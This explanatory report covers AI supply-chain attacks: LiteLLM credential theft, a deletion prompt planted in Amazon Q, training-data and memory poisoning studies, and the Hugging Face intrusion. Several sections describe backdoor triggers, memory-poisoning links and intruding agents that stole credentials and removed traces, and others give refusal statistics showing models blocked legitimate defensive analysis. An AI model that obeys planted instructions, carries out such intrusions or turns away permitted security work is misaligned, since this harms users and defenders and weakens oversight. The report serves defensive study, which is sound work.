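On 27 May someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The company quickly noticed and removed the file but forgot to cancel the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the system, whose agents wrote code and proposed changes to LiteLLM's projects on GitHub. The system needed a GitHub credential to propose changes. Instead of creating a limited one, LiteLLM had given it a token belonging to the owner of its whole GitHub account, which gave the attacker control of every project. GitHub didn't require a second login step before sensitive changes,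 because it treats tokens of this type as having already passed that check.

The attacker used this access to steal two engineers' tokens and credentials for several internal systems, looking mainly for keys to AI services. The attacker then redirected the release process to a malicious copy of the software. LiteLLM normally required approval from a special account tied to a device in its office. That week it had relaxed the rule to speed up releases, so one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway, though more conspicuously.

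LiteLLM had given the agents a credential far more powerful than their work required, which made it worth stealing. The agents made no errors in this case, and nobody had to trick a model.

PyPI carried the tampered version from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC. According to the security company Wiz, users downloaded it about 49,000 times. These downloads are separate from the 47,000 in March. The malware ran whenever Python started, took the AI keys from the gateway's database and installed a backdoor, a hidden way for the attacker to return to the machine.

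*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reported, citing Wiz's findings, that within about four and a half hours of the upload the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. When criminals run models on stolen accounts, the owners are billed. By 26 October no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach, but the tests show that somebody's credentials had been stolen and still worked, or at least that the attacker thought they might.

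### The instruction planted in Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant that programmers can add to Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software. Version 1.84.0 of this extension contained an instruction to delete the user's files and cloud resources, according to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025).

Nudge Security reported that the attacker submitted the change as a pull request, a proposal that a project's maintainers normally review. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, said in a bulletin that the attacker had obtained an access token and used it to add the code to the extension's public repository. Amazon's release process then automatically included the code in a release.

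The added code ran when the programmer opened Visual Studio Code. It was supposed to send the instruction to Q's command-line agent, which can run commands on the programmer's computer. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of software flaws, explains that a syntax error kept the code from calling the agent. The agent never received the instruction, so it deleted nothing.

On 23 July, Amazon's first notice, AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), described a "potentially unapproved code modification" that someone had "attempted", and stated that no users were affected. By then Amazon had cancelled the credentials, removed the code and replaced the extension with version 1.85. In its fuller bulletin, Amazon acknowledged that the malicious code "was distributed with the extension" and said the attacker's syntax error had prevented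 harm. Both notices are consistent with there being no damage, but the first wrongly gives the impression that Amazon stopped the attack before release.

### Malware written in plain language

The LiteLLM malware was conventional in that the attackers had to program each step, including which files to look for and where to send them. If an agent is already installed on the victim's machine, an attacker can describe the result they want and let the agent find the files and choose the commands. The same instruction might work on both a laptop and a cloud server. It may also get past security software that looks for malicious code, as the PDF described by Proofpoint did. The commands that delete the files would come from a program that the company chose to install and expects to change files.

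The method has disadvantages for the attacker too. A model may misunderstand the instruction or refuse it. Kodathala tested 15 models in eight attack scenarios based on recorded agent failures, and refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100% among the models that completed the tests. An instruction to delete everything is also easier to recognise than a disguised program, but only if somebody reviews the code before release. The attacker still needed some ordinary code to start the agent, and because that code failed, nobody knows what Q would have done.

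The email in EchoLeak came from an outsider, and software can reduce an agent's privileges while the agent reads such an email. The tampered Amazon Q extension, however, would have passed its planted instruction to the agent as if the programmer had typed it. A system like CaMeL, which makes a plan from the user's request before it looks at outside content, would have treated the planted deletion instruction as the user's request. The remaining protection would have been least privilege, applied to the programmer's own credentials.

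### Would ordinary precautions have helped?

Many organisations could have avoided both LiteLLM attacks by specifying exact package versions in a lock file. A lock file also records a checksum for each package, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations in March simply took the newest version. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the tampered versions. A programmer who installed one of these packages in March could therefore have installed LiteLLM without knowing it.

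LiteLLM's official ready-made copy of the gateway used fixed versions and escaped the March attack. In October the attacker published tampered copies of the gateway itself. Organisations that requested the copy labelled "latest", or even "main-stable", received the malware until LiteLLM removed it at 14:20 UTC. These labels don't tie an organisation to one version, because the software they point to can change from one day to the next.

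Pinning software to one version also preserves that version's flaws. In March, LiteLLM advised users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier. All versions from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 were later found to have a SQL injection flaw in the code that checks keys, according to Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Security Update*. An organization that followed the March advice and never upgraded could have avoided the stolen-credential attack but left its gateway open to SQL injection, a much older type of attack.

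Delaying updates would have protected users from both LiteLLM attacks. PyPI suggests setting the installer to ignore any version less than, say, three days old, and PyPI had blocked both tampered releases within three hours. A delay only helps if someone discovers the problem in the meantime. In March, people discovered the malware partly because it crashed machines, and a better-written version might have gone undetected for more than three days. Programmers could also have delayed updates to the Amazon Q extension, with the same limitation.

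Delaying updates also delays bug fixes. After March, FutureSearch routinely stayed a release or two behind on LiteLLM, and it then suffered a billing fault that a newer version had already fixed (FutureSearch, 2026). Delaying a security fix is riskier, particularly now that attackers exploit published flaws so quickly. PyPI therefore recommends pairing the delay with a scanner that lets security updates through. LiteLLM has begun giving some users fixes for its most severe flaws privately before publishing them, because it fears that attackers with AI agents can work out the flaw from the fix (LiteLLM, 2026).

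Short-lived credentials would also have helped. The March attackers published with a PyPI token that stayed valid until somebody cancelled it. PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature instead gives a project's build pipeline a new, short-lived token for each release. FutureSearch argues that this would have prevented the March attack, but the tampered Trivy scanner was running inside the pipeline and might have been able to publish from there, unless LiteLLM had kept scanning separate from publishing.

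LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers after March, but an attacker still took over its official release process in October. LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed the malware, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. The master key that LiteLLM leaked in May still worked four and a half months later, and an expiring key would have stopped the attack much earlier.

Customers could also use short-lived credentials. Many credentials that lasted an hour would have expired by the time the October attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials, about four and a half hours after the upload. The backdoor could still have let the attacker collect new ones, so an affected organisation would have had to clean or replace the machine before issuing replacements.

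Another precaution is to install fewer packages. In May 2026 attackers published a tampered version of the package that the AI company Mistral provides for accessing its models. LiteLLM also connects users to Mistral's models, but the attack did not affect it because it sends requests to Mistral directly and had never installed the package.

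## Poisoned training data: the 250-document experiment

Signatures and checksums do not protect against harmful behaviour a model learned in training. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that planting 250 documents in a language model's training data could make it produce gibberish whenever a particular word appeared in its input. The researchers trained the models for the experiment, so no organisation depended on them.

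The researchers had used data poisoning to plant a *backdoor*, which in a model means hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. This differs from the backdoor in the LiteLLM malware.

### How a model learns a backdoor

A language model's behaviour depends on its *parameters*, the numbers used in its calculations. During training, the model predicts the next token in one document after another, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly each time to make the correct token more likely. If a strange word appears in a few hundred documents and nonsense always follows it, the model learns to produce nonsense after that word, which is called the trigger. The model otherwise behaves normally because the rest of its training text doesn't follow this pattern. A company testing the model before using it is very unlikely to type the trigger by chance, so the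 model will pass.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used the word SUDO in angle brackets as their trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half or double the usual amount of data. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

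The researchers measured success by *perplexity*, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 20 means, roughly, that each token was as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely ones. Each model continued 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text had noticeably deteriorated.

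The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. In one example from Anthropic, the largest model continued the introduction to a medical paper fluently, but produced random words in several languages when the researchers added the trigger to the same passage.

This is a denial of service, an attack on availability. A refund agent with this backdoor could not produce a valid tool call while the trigger was in its prompt, so it would fail on any email containing the trigger but still handle the rest. To stop the agent completely, an attacker would also have to get the trigger into text that the shop's software adds to every prompt.

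### Why the attacker's cost need not grow

The researchers normally used about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computing. That is 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 contained 420,000 tokens. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. The last column of the table shows how many documents of the same length would make up that share.

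| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

In the experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough for both the smallest and the largest model. If the attack depended on the poisoned share of the training data, the largest model would have required about 22 times as many documents as the smallest. A larger model also trains on more of the web, which gives an attacker more places to plant poisoned documents.

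The paper's summary gives the range of training data as 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, but the 6 billion figure is for the 600-million-parameter model trained on half the usual data. The poisoned documents' average length of 1,680 tokens is higher than their recipe suggests, since 400 to 900 random tokens and 1,000 characters of English would usually come to less than 1,200 tokens. This is probably because the researchers took the random tokens from another system's vocabulary, and their own models split the resulting text into more pieces. Shorter documents would make the shares in the table even smaller.

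Other tests by Souly and colleagues supported the result. In one, they trained existing models further to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. However, the pattern does not hold for every attack. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes another attack that used further training, and its success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples.

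### Getting the documents into the data

Anthropic argues that the attacker's main obstacle is getting any chosen text into a developer's training data, rather than the number of documents needed. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely an attacker is to get text into training data by posting comments on other people's websites. The researchers found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 archived web pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to remove poor-quality pages. Together, these rates imply a success rate of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to get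 250 into the data. The researchers give a range of 100,000 to a million pages and consider that feasible with automated posting. They posted nothing on live sites, some of which would have blocked the comments.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish of the kind used in the 250-document experiment, but that about two-thirds of planted false claims survived. Attackers may therefore have more success with readable false claims than with gibberish.

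Some opponents of AI are already trying to spoil training data. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied tools that feed false or meaningless pages to the programs that collect web text. They found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl, and one page in FineWeb, a public training set. That is more than 250 documents, but they do not share a trigger, and most came from a tool meant to waste the collectors' time. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, a service that produces plausible text and code with deliberate errors. Zhang and colleagues found defects in 66.5% of the Poison Fountain code they checked by hand. Yet 93.6% of its code passed a standard set of filters, which check the form of code but not its correctness, compared with 95.0% of real code.

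### From gibberish to harmful commands

Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, and models with 13 billion parameters are small by commercial standards. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous backdoor, which made an AI agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on web text containing planted documents, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Someone working at Anthropic might include such a path in an ordinary request, so the attacker would not have to deliver the trigger.

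When poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the training data, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test requests, compared with 51.9% for the mid-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a string of rare characters, the rate was only 10.5% even for the largest. The most effective documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if documenting a routine software fix, and contained no sample conversations that a filter could look for.

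The 0.1% share amounted to about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare-character trigger worked on 1.4% of requests in a single training run, and the researchers did not test the file-path trigger with that number. Their results therefore show that poisoned web text can plant a harmful command, but not that 250 documents would be enough.

The evidence on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning is mixed. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* reports that, among 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones learned harmful behaviour more readily when given further training on poisoned data. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another and found that later training as an assistant removed more of that preference in larger models. None of these studies poisoned the original training data of a model with more than 13 billion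 parameters.

### Clean data can make poison stronger

When an organisation trains a model further on its own data, a large amount of clean data may not dilute the effect of any poison. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean data strengthened the poison's effect.

They instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the model on these lists, and it never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the new copy answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. (Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up another's habits from unrelated text if both start out as the same model.)

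Clarke and colleagues suggest that when a model trains only on the poisoned lists, the number task and the name always occur together, so the model mostly learns to link German to the task. They suggest that adding clean lists, which contain the same task without the German, makes the name a better explanation for the German. The effect also occurred with more worrying behaviour. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating that followed an instruction inviting it. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate of harmful answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%.

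Suppose the kitchenware shop buys a set of sample customer conversations, trains a test model on them and finds nothing wrong. If it then trains the finished model on a mix of those conversations and its own clean ones, that model could have a backdoor that the test model lacked. The shop would need to test the finished model too, although it could still miss a backdoor if it doesn't know the trigger.

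### Removing a backdoor

Further clean training sometimes weakens or removes a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a case in which it completely deactivated one. But the file-path backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted was as strong after three stages of clean training as after the first. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that harmless training by trial and reward can strengthen an almost inactive backdoor.

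A less direct method is meant for defenders who don't know the trigger. They plant a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger to displace the first, then train the model to forget the harmless one. In 115 experiments in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors and the second removed almost all the rest. The researchers could check the result because they knew the original triggers, but a real defender could not.

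Other attempts to make models forget have been less successful. According to *Position* (2026), existing methods often fail to remove poisoned behaviour even when the defender has the exact examples that caused it. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without those examples, which is expensive and requires identifying them.

### Poisoned documents and memories

Most organisations never train a model, but many give one a store of documents to search, as when Copilot searches a company's files. An attacker who can add documents to the store can poison it without touching the model. *TRIS* (2026) describes the original demonstration. Each planted document contained text resembling the expected question, so that the search would find it, and text that led the model to the attacker's answer. Planting five documents per question produced that answer more than 90% of the time.

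In the kitchenware shop, five false pages among the help files could make the agent give customers the wrong returns address. Unlike an instruction in a single email, the pages would affect everyone who asked until somebody deleted them. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also lists attacks that make a system refuse to answer, which would reduce availability.

Some agents also have a *memory*, a set of notes saved in one conversation for use in later ones. If an instruction hidden in a web page is saved there, it can keep influencing the agent long after the user has closed the page. Companies are already trying this. Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in links that appeared in email over 60 days. Many were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which opened the user's assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as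 a trusted source. Microsoft said the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Its examples of serious harm, such as a finance chief choosing a supplier on biased advice, were hypothetical.

Laboratory tests show that such notes can also change what agents do. Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, found that attackers could poison all five memory systems they tested, though the effects varied widely. In the *MemSecBench* (2026) tests, the poisoned entry was still in memory in 84.2% of cases, and the attack achieved its final aim in 50.3%. Some earlier success rates were higher, but *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that they came largely from idealised settings. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving notes freely makes agents better at long tasks and easier to poison,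 so limiting what they save would reduce the risk but also make their memory less useful.

### Has this disrupted a real organisation?

There is no documented case of an organisation's operations stopping because of poisoned training data, documents or agent memory. Zhang and colleagues traced poisoned pages into public archives but reported no disruption. Vectra AI, a security company, says in *Data poisoning* that none of the surveys and analysts' reports it checked gives a figure for how often such attacks happen. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) describes an underground trade in poisoning Chinese models, but its summary is machine-written and names no disrupted organisation.

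This is less reassuring than it would be for an attack that shuts down computers, because a victim of poisoning might see only a few wrong answers and attribute them to the ordinary unreliability of language models.

### Noticing the damage and repairing it

Gibberish would be easy to notice, because customers would complain and the agent's tool calls would fail. Wrong but plausible actions are harder to spot, and standard tests of a model's ability do not help. After initial training, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on such tests, and their clean one 58.3%. An organisation is more likely to notice wrong actions if it compares them with independent records, for example by checking refunds against returned kettles. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which can stop a harmful one whatever the trigger was. To find poisoned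 memories, Microsoft suggests reviewing saved notes and searching email for AI-assistant links containing words such as "remember" and "trusted source".

Suppose the shop trains its model further every month, and in July its accountant finds dozens of refunds for kettles that nobody returned. All the requests contain the same odd phrase, and the first dates from 3 May. The model must have been poisoned by then, but the backdoor could have been there for months before anyone used the phrase. Restoring the April version, as one would restore an ordinary system from backup, might not help, because it might have the same backdoor.

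The shop should first take the payment key away from the agent and have clerks issue refunds. Because it knows the phrase, it can then test each saved version of the model, working backwards until it finds one that rejects the false requests. It must also remove the poisoned conversations from its training data, or the next round of training will restore the backdoor. If the shop had not found the phrase, it would have no reliable way to tell which versions were clean. It could retrain from an original model, using data whose origins it can check, or rent a model from another developer. But either model might have been trained on the same poisoned web pages.

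Document stores and memories are easier to repair because people can delete individual entries, if they know which ones are poisoned. *memorywire* (2026) scored seven repair methods on how well they removed poison, kept useful entries and stopped the poison from returning. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64, while a tool that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036. A plausible false fact doesn't look suspicious, so the organisation needs a record of where each entry came from.

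The repair must also cover whatever the agent derived from the bad entry, such as summaries and later notes. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that a repair reaches only the copies somebody has found. In the MemSecBench tests, repairs both removed the poison and preserved the good memories in only 56.1% of the cases where poisoning had succeeded. If there are enough poisoned entries to support one another, *MemAudit* (2026) suggests restoring the whole memory to an earlier state, which again requires knowing a date before the damage began.

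*Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that an agent restored to an earlier state may repeat actions it has already taken, such as sending a payment. The shop would need to check the payment company's records before switching its refund agent back on, so that the agent did not refund the same kettles twice.

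## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

A malicious dataset can attack the computer that opens it, even before a model is trained on the data. In July 2026, intruders used one to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online. Over a weekend, they ran code on dozens of the company's servers and took credentials for several internal systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the intruders were AI agents from an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, acting without human direction.

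### A platform that many organisations share

Hugging Face does for AI models roughly what PyPI does for Python packages. Developers upload a model's parameters, also called weights, and other people download them to run on their own computers. A model whose weights anyone can download is called *open-weight*. The site also stores datasets for training and testing, and hosts small applications called Spaces. It includes work from competing companies and countries. Stan (2026) reported in *Hugging Face CEO* that Chinese models account for 41% of its downloads. Hugging Face also makes its own datasets, including FineWeb, the training set in which Zhang and colleagues found a poisoned page.

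Suppose the kitchenware shop stops renting a model and instead runs an open-weight one, which each server downloads from Hugging Face at startup. If Hugging Face went offline, the servers already running would keep answering customers, but the shop could not add or replace any. If an intruder altered the model on Hugging Face, every new server would load the altered version, as would any other organisation that downloaded it. The shop's refund agent could then have a backdoor even though nobody had touched the shop's computers or training data.

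The shop could reduce both risks by keeping its own copy of the model and checking the copy's fingerprint, as a lock file does for packages. That would not help if the intruder had altered the model before the shop first downloaded it.

### From a dataset to the internal network

Hugging Face's servers process the datasets that people upload, for example to make them searchable. A dataset often includes settings that specify where its data is and how to load it, so the server processing it follows a stranger's instructions. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation of the two flaws that made this dangerous. One let a dataset obtain the contents of the server's own files, including credentials, and the other let text in the settings run as code.

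The flaw that allowed code to run was related to SQL injection and, unlike prompt injection, has a reliable fix. Hugging Face has closed both flaws.

The agents also needed Hugging Face accounts. According to OpenAI, they found 14 access tokens that users had left exposed on the internet and that still allowed changes.

Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The technology company noze gives a daily count in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, its summary of the victim's technical report:

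| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Preparation outside Hugging Face |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through groups of servers |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, keeping access and removing traces |

The total therefore includes work the agents did before they got into Hugging Face's own systems. They then spent roughly two and a half days inside, according to an extract from the company's report in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. On the Saturday they averaged one action every 11 seconds.

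That evening, a single stolen credential gave the agents administrator rights over several clusters, which are groups of servers managed together. Someone had mistakenly given the credential's account far more access than it needed. The agents also found a key for issuing identity tokens, so they could make valid tokens instead of stealing them. Another key let them join the company's private network, where they reached 181 devices, according to noze.

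Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts and credits this system with linking the signals that revealed the intrusion, though this took time. Several security tools had raised alerts during the attack, but noze writes that nothing combined them or marked them as urgent enough. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that serious signals reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

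### The damage and the repairs

Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had removed the intruders' access, rebuilt the compromised servers, and cancelled and replaced the affected credentials. It had also begun replacing other credentials as a precaution. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation, but Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). Hugging Face had cancelled them without knowing whose agents the intruders were.

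Hugging Face also advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unfamiliar activity. Someone with one token on one laptop could do this in minutes. An organisation that used its token in dozens of automated jobs would have to update every one, and any job it missed would fail once the organisation cancelled the old token.

There is no sign that the service stopped. Hugging Face apologised for "any disruption" but reported no outage. Pingoru's *Is Hugging Face down?*, which tracks the company's status page, lists a three-day slowdown of downloads in the Asia-Pacific region in September as the longest incident of the past year. This is weak evidence about July, because there could have been a shorter interruption or one that the company did not post.

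The confirmed harm was mostly to confidentiality. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which appeared to contain material about the test the agents were taking, including solutions. The agents also read records of searches on the dataset server. OpenAI acknowledged in August that agents had also copied private test data into a public Hugging Face dataset.

The agents gained access that let them change Hugging Face's source code, and they submitted a proposed change, but the company's review found no unauthorised alterations. Its published packages matched their expected fingerprints, and it found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. If the agents had altered a package, the intrusion could have spread to Hugging Face's users, as happened to users in the LiteLLM attacks.

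The agents did not delete anything through the company's cloud account either. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the technical report, said every destructive cloud command the agents sent included a setting that only simulates the action (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) interprets this as exploration rather than sabotage.

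Hugging Face's customers were therefore fortunate that the agents were not trying to stop the service. An intruder with administrator rights over several clusters could probably have shut down or erased much of it. Recovery would then have depended on whether the company had backups that the intruder could not reach with those rights.

Much of this account comes from Hugging Face, which has an interest in reporting limited damage. OpenAI's later investigation, which used outside advisers including the security company CrowdStrike, supports Hugging Face's description of how far the agents got. Hugging Face had meanwhile asked OpenAI for complete records of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026).

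### AI models that refused to help

Hugging Face also depended on AI to investigate the attack. At one minute per action, a person would need 293 hours to read all 17,600 actions. The agents had encoded much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered once they had worked out the encoding. Hugging Face could not be sure it had cancelled all the stolen credentials until it knew which ones they were.

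The staff first gave the logs to Anthropic's Opus and Fable, commercial models that they reached over the internet. To analyse an attack, a model has to read the attacker's commands and malicious code, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked these requests. The models "refused a large part of that work", according to the technical report quoted by Forlini.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They ran it on Hugging Face's own computers, which kept the credentials in the logs from going to an outside provider. They used the model to reconstruct the attack in hours, which Hugging Face says would usually take days.

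The refusals delayed the investigation, although Hugging Face has not said by how long. They probably did not prolong the intrusion itself. The company retrieved some of the agents' logs while it was stopping the attack, so much of the analysis must have come afterwards. Running AI models is Hugging Face's business, so it could find a substitute more easily than most companies. The kitchenware shop would have had to find a suitable model, rent computers powerful enough to run it and learn how to use it while its systems were still at risk.

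Hugging Face therefore recommends choosing and testing a self-hosted model before an incident. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes this advice as keeping the safeguards on hosted commercial models and using the self-hosted model as a fallback for work the hosted models reject.

A fallback is also useful when a model is withdrawn, not just when it refuses a request. In June 2026, Anthropic took Fable 5 offline days after its release, following a US government order that restricted foreigners' access to it, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*. A security team that had built its procedures around the model would have lost it with almost no warning.

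The technology company WWT reports in *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* that some attackers now also provoke refusals on purpose, by putting text in their malware that is meant to trigger a model's safeguards. This is an attack on the availability of the AI system that is supposed to examine the malware. The attackers need no access to that system, because defenders give it the text when they submit the malware.

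### Why providers cannot easily tell who is asking

A provider's safeguards have to classify a request mainly by its text. A question about how a piece of malware stays on a computer could come from a victim trying to remove it or a criminal trying to copy it. If claiming to be a defender were enough to get an answer, criminals would make the same claim.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this difficulty affects defenders. The study examined 2,390 legitimate requests that students sent to AI models during an American competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers as refusals.

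The refusal rate depended heavily on the task. Models refused 43.8% of requests for help in making a system harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests.

Models refused students' requests more often when the students said they were authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned being on the defending team or taking part in the competition, compared with 11.6% of the rest. The requests that mentioned authorisation might simply have been riskier, so the researchers rewrote the refused ones without the claim. The refusal rate for the whole group then fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the claim itself caused many of the refusals. Attackers often pretend to be security researchers, and the models may have learned to associate such claims with attacks.

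The three models in the study date from 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The study also found no refusals for log analysis, the task that failed at Hugging Face. The results probably differ because the students' questions about logs contained little attack material, while Hugging Face submitted thousands of real attack commands.

An AI agent that responds to intrusions automatically may be unable to reword a refused request or do the job by hand, as a person could. Campbell and colleagues warn that it could leave a system exposed while reporting that the work is complete. Such an agent's instructions would usually state that it is authorised, and in the researchers' data such statements made refusals more likely.

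Loosening the safeguards for everyone would help attackers too. The intruding agents faced fewer restrictions than Hugging Face's staff because OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for the test. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, argues that the unequal availability of models is making software harder to secure. But, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out, the incident does not show that releasing more models publicly would have prevented it. Criminals can download GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did.

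AI providers have started to check who their customers are. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a programme for vetted defenders in February, five months before the intrusion. In April the company added a model with fewer restrictions on legitimate security work, including analysing suspicious programs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Anthropic has a similar Cyber Verification Program, which WWT advises organisations to join.

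After the intrusion, OpenAI (2026) admitted Hugging Face to its programme. On 10 August, it also began letting approved security companies use its specialised models in their work for customers, including incident response (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). The safeguards can include identity checks, logging and human oversight. Customers do not get direct access to the models, so a small organisation that can hire one of these companies can benefit without being vetted itself. OpenAI has also announced a pilot to give access and training to American state and local defenders, including those at water systems.

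These programmes verify identity outside the prompt, so a stranger cannot gain access just by typing a false claim. They work best for organisations that enrol before they need help, since a company under attack has little time to wait for approval. They also make vetted accounts worth stealing, because a thief could use one to access a model with fewer restrictions.

### New methods and ordinary weaknesses

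The entry route was partly specific to AI. Other kinds of file can also run code when opened, but an AI platform accepts datasets from strangers and processes them automatically, close to its own systems. Hugging Face called its data-processing pipeline the place where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed". An organisation that downloads datasets can face the same danger if its software runs code that comes with them. It can limit the danger by opening each dataset on an isolated machine that holds no credentials and cannot reach the internal network.

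AI also made the attackers more persistent. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026). Most of their actions failed, but they could quickly try something else, and they kept working through the night and the weekend. A defender who relies on intruders getting tired or giving up after a few hundred failures is less protected against such agents. This concern also applies to the wider rise in attacks run with AI.

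Much more familiar mistakes let the agents spread. A shared account had too many rights, a signing key was stored where a compromised program could read it, and a network key was kept on a server that processed outsiders' data. noze considers these mistakes more important than the previously unknown flaws in the dataset software, and the technical report it summarises ends with a similar point: "Machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders."

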